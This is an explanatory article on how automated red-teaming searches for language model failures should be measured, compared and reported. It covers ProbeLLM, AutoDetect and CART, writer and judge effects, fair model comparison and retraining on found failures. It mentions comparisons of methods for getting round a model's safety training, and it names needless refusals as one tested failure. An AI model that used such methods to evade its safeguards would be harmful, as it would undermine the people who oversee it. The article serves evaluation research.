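Even if people have confirmed every failure, a search's overall failure rate describes the questions the search chose, not the questions people ask. To find out how much a region matters to users, a developer has to multiply its failure rate by its share of real use.

Suppose a model fails 60% of questions about intervals from BC to AD and 8% of requests to summarize an email.

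| Region | Failure rate | Share of real use | Added to the overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals from BC to AD | 60% | 0.1% | 0.06 percentage points |
| Email summaries | 8% | 20% | 1.6 percentage points |

A search would rank the date questions first, but fixing the email summaries would prevent about 27 times as many failures. If 90 of the search's 100 questions were about dates and 10 asked for email summaries, its failure rate would be about 55%. Across users' real requests of these two kinds, the failure rate would be about 8%.

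A rare region's share of use is hard to measure. A random sample of 10,000 real conversations would include about ten on BC-to-AD intervals, and a count of ten is compatible with a true share from 0.05% to 0.18%. The failure rate also has to hold for users' versions of the question, which may be easier than the ones a search generates.

Some developers already report the two kinds of figure separately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, has one section for challenging prompts and another for representative ones. OpenAI built the challenging set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that error rates on that set don't represent average traffic.

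A rare region can still deserve attention if its failures do serious harm. A bad reply to someone in a psychotic episode, for example, can do far more damage than a date that is off by a year. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* explains that these conversations are so rare that the company also tests its models on examples chosen to provoke bad responses. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, a news report on that work, about 0.01% of messages indicate a problem such as psychosis or mania, and an update to GPT-5 raised the share of desirable responses from 27% to 92%. Even if the old model had mishandled 73% of all such messages, that would be about 7 in every 100,000 messages. The true number was probably lower if the 27% came from one of the deliberately difficult tests.

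### What a higher rate shows about a search method

The table gives the failure rates ProbeLLM found for five of its 12 target models, with GPT-5.2 writing the questions. Each column is a benchmark that supplied the starting questions.

| Target model | MMLU (academic subjects) | SuperGLUE (language) | MBPP (coding) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
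| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 71% | 90% | 75% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68% | 50% | 62% | 59% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 46% | 54% | 43% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36% | 43% | 46% | 41% | 43% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 31% | 32% | 46% | 40% |

Llama-3.1-8B is probably the weakest of these models, since it did worst in every column by a wide margin. The smaller differences are much weaker evidence, because each target answered different questions, which the search built from that target's own failures. Results also vary between searches of the same model. Huang and colleagues report failure rates of 76% and 65% for GPT-4o mini on coding in two separate experiments with 100 questions each, a gap that could be chance.

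On Llama-3.1-8B, ProbeLLM had a higher failure rate than AutoDetect with all five sets of starting questions. The gap was smallest for MMLU (86% against 67%) and largest for coding (90% against 46%). However, Huang and colleagues tested their own shortened version of AutoDetect, which stopped after three rounds. The first round used existing benchmark questions, so this version had at most two rounds to learn from the target's mistakes, compared with ten in the original.

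AutoDetect and ProbeLLM also scored answers differently. AutoDetect's judge gave each answer 1 to 5 points, and only a 1 or 2 counted as a low score. ProbeLLM's judge chooses only between correct and incorrect. If the reported failure rates use AutoDetect's low-score cutoff, a half-right answer could pass under AutoDetect and fail under ProbeLLM. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the methods have different aims and offer the comparison only as a point of reference.

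The way researchers count failures can affect the reported failure rate more than the search method does. In the same comparison, the target got 46% of PAIR's MMLU questions wrong, but PAIR's "final attack success rate" was 95%. The second figure is presumably the share of attempts that eventually produced a failure, however many questions they took.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a similar mismatch in a published comparison of two methods for getting round a model's safety training. One method had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. But the first made 392 tries at each harmful request and submitted the most promising answer, while the second made only one. If each try has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, 392 tries will produce at least one about 98% of the time.

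A high failure rate may also mean only that every model fails the questions. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a test's value depends on how differently safe and unsafe models perform on it. Suppose an unsafe model fails a test 90% of the time and a safe one fails it 10% of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the safe model fails 85% of the time, a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.06. A search for ordinary mistakes has the same problem if it finds mostly ambiguous questions, since strong and weak models will both fail them.

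ProbeLLM's higher rates show that it was better than this version of AutoDetect at producing questions that the judge marked as failures. To show that it is better at finding weaknesses, researchers would need to spend the same amount of money on both methods and count the distinct regions of failure that a retest confirms.

### Changing the model that writes the questions

Huang and colleagues also ran ProbeLLM with two other generators, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows each target's average failure rate over four of the five benchmarks.

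| Target model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes | Llama-3.3-70B writes | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 56% | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41% | 56% | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 46% | 14 |
| Ministral 8B | 55% | 61% | 6 |

When Claude wrote the questions, Gemini had the lowest failure rate of the four models. When Llama wrote them, Gemini tied for the second highest. Huang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the relative trends are consistent, that ProbeLLM is robust to the choice of generator, and that stronger generators expose more severe failures. The last conclusion is hard to reconcile with the table, because Llama-3.3-70B is the older and generally weaker of the two generators.

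A rival explanation is that a weaker generator writes more faulty questions. If Claude's questions were all sound, and the judge marked every answer to a faulty question as wrong, about 36% of Llama's questions would have to be faulty to explain the whole increase in Gemini's failure rate. For coding alone, where the rate rose from 20% to 71%, the share would have to be 64%. Both shares are far higher than the 6.4% of reference answers that human auditors found to be wrong in ProbeLLM's questions.

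But the search could have multiplied Llama's mistakes. When Llama wrote the coding questions for Gemini, 82% of them were variations on earlier questions, compared with 50% when Claude wrote them. A variation on a faulty question is likely to be faulty too. Faulty questions may therefore explain much of the increase, though Llama may also have found some topics that are harder for Gemini.

To decide between the explanations, people could check 100 random questions from each generator, including ones Gemini passed, without knowing which model wrote them. They would remove the faulty questions and recalculate Gemini's failure rate on the rest. If the two rates were still far apart, Llama would have found harder material, but if they became similar, most of the extra failures would have come from faulty questions Llama wrote.

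### CART and the choice of writer and judge

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment on this question. The name stands for Closed-Loop Adaptive Red Teaming, and red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The Microsoft researchers looked for unsafe behaviour, invented facts, overconfidence and needless refusals.

CART sorts its tests into 12 risk categories and first tries each category once. After that, it often chooses categories by Thompson sampling, which draws a random failure rate for each category based on its results so far and picks the category with the highest draw. If a category has *f* failures in *n* tests, the draw comes from a Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1) distribution. A category with three failures in five tests has an average draw of 0.57, while one with no failure in its only test has an average of 0.33. In a choice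 between these two, CART would still pick the second about 21% of the time, so early failures in one category don't stop it from testing others.

The researchers compared CART with replaying fixed test cases. They drew on 4,090 cases and tested seven models, including some that could use simulated tools such as email and databases. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote CART's questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged the answers in both conditions. Every model with a replay result failed more often under CART than under replay. The difference was largest in the tests with tools, where replay produced almost no failures.

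The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning from earlier answers. CART's questions were new or rewritten, while the replayed ones were not, so a version that rewrote cases without using verdicts would be a better control.

Zhang and colleagues warn that their rates describe what the search discovered, not how often failures occur in deployment. In one of their runs, the first failure came at question 13. The CART search then focused on the weakest areas, and 58 of the 87 questions after the opening scan came from two categories. The run's failure rate therefore depends heavily on those two categories, whether or not users often encounter them.

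They also tested Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with every pairing of seven question writers and seven judges. Across these 49 runs, its failure rate ranged from 8.1%, with Gemini writing and Claude judging, to 77.0%, with GPT-5.5 writing and Gemini judging.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the choice of writer accounts for 73.9% of the variation between runs, the choice of judge for 5.6%, and the pairing of the two for 20.5%. Each pairing had only one run, so the last figure includes chance. The split also depends heavily on GPT-5.5, whose questions produced an average failure rate of 58%, compared with 13% to 26% for the other writers. Without GPT-5.5 as a writer, the same calculation gives about 40% for the writer, 22% for the judge, and 38% for the pairing and chance.

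When GPT-5.5 wrote the questions, the failure rate was 27.7% with Claude as the judge and 77.0% with Gemini. Part of this gap may come from the judges scoring similar answers differently, and part from their verdicts steering the search toward different questions. When all seven judges scored the same answers to the fixed cases, they each marked between 0% and 5.5% as failures.

A larger budget wouldn't have made these seven results converge. Zhang and colleagues tracked them as the number of cases grew and found that their average moved by only 0.1 points between 225 and 285 cases. Each search's rate was stable, as they say, but the rates settled at very different levels, so a stable rate can still depend on the choice of writer and judge.

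### Comparing two models fairly

Searching two models separately and comparing their failure rates doesn't show which is better, because each model faces different questions. Giving both models the questions from one search is unfair to the model that was searched. Suppose models A and B are equally good overall but have different weaknesses. In the regions that a search finds for A, A fails 60% of questions and B fails 20%. In the regions found for B, the figures are reversed. A developer who tests only A's regions will wrongly conclude that B is much better.

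A fairer comparison uses the weaknesses of both:

1. Search each model with the same generator, judge, starting questions and budget.
2. Take the same number of regions from each search and combine them, merging any that overlap.
3. Write new questions for every region, using writers who don't know which model it came from.
4. Give both models the same new questions, with the same settings and number of attempts.

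In the example, both models would now have a failure rate of 40%. Reporting the results separately for A's regions and B's regions also helps, because the combined figure hides how the two models' weaknesses differ.

Testing two models on the same questions makes the comparison more precise. Suppose there are 400 questions, of which both models fail 100, only A fails 65 and only B fails 40. A's failure rate is 6.25 points higher, with a margin of error of about 5 points. If each model had answered a different set of 400 questions, the margin would be nearly 7 points, and the difference could be due to chance.

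People also need to check the judge's errors separately for each model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true failure rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers, but the observed failure rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each system. For example, these rates would result if the judge flagged 76% of the first system's failures and 16% of its other answers, but 90% of the second system's failures and 30% of its other answers.

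This comparison covers only regions where at least one search found a weakness. A developer would still need a random sample of real requests to estimate which model would fail users less often.

### Whether training repairs the region

A developer who trains a model on failures found by a search wants the model to improve across the whole region, not just on those questions. Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two models on mixtures of failures that ProbeLLM had found and, to prevent forgetting, questions the models had already answered correctly. Each model wrote eight answers to each question, and GPT-5.2 gave each answer a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't.

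Both models improved on a test set made up mostly of questions they had failed before training. The gains grew until the training set reached about 150 to 200 questions, then shrank slightly. Huang and colleagues suggest that larger sets contained too many similar failures. Scores on ordinary benchmark questions stayed about the same, so the training doesn't seem to have damaged the models' general abilities.

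The experiment doesn't show whether the training repaired whole regions. The test questions also came from ProbeLLM's searches, and Huang and colleagues don't state that they kept them separate from the training questions. Even if no question appeared in both sets, ProbeLLM creates variations on earlier questions, so the test could have included near-copies of the training questions.

Using GPT-5.2 for the rewards creates another problem, because it is also ProbeLLM's usual judge. If a reference answer is wrong, the model is rewarded for learning the mistake. Its score would then rise on any test question whose reference answer has the same mistake, even though its answers had become worse. People should therefore check the reference answers before training and use a different judge for the final test.

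For the model that counts a year 0, four questions would help distinguish a real repair from a narrower change.

| Question after training | Correct answer | What the question tests |
|---|---|---|
| Years from 27 BC to AD 68, used in training | 94 | Whether the model learned this answer |
| Years from 12 BC to AD 37, never used | 48 | Whether the improvement extends to new dates |
| Age in AD 20 of a tree planted in 10 BC | 29 | Whether it extends to another kind of question |
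| Years from 490 BC to 323 BC | 167 | Whether the model now subtracts a year when it shouldn't |

A real test would give the model the same questions, many of each kind, before and after training. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping training and test questions separate, then testing the trained model on unused starting cases and with new searches. A new search can find weaknesses that remain or that training introduced, but its failure rate isn't directly comparable to the first search's because it will choose different questions.

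### What a report should include

Another team can't check a failure rate without knowing how the researchers produced it. Zhang and colleagues keep full records of their questions, answers and verdicts, but acknowledge that their paper lacks some sample sizes, confidence intervals, matched random seeds and complete replay results. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports useful checks alongside its discovery rate: the share of false alarms in an expert audit, and how often a failure recurs in independent trials.

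A report on a weakness search should include:

- the exact version of the target model and its settings, including its instructions and any tools it could use;
- the generator and judge, the instructions given to each, the starting questions, the budget, the rule for stopping and the number of separate runs;
- the definition of a failure, the number of attempts allowed per question, and the treatment of timeouts and discarded questions;
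- every question, reference answer, target answer and verdict, including the passes;
- the number of regions the search examined, with a description of each reported region that is clear enough for someone else to write new questions from;
- for each region retested, the number of new questions, who wrote them, how many the target failed and the confidence interval;
- the number of flagged and unflagged answers that people reviewed and the errors they found, listed separately for each target model and search method;
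- each region's estimated share of real use and the source of that estimate, or a statement that the share is unknown.
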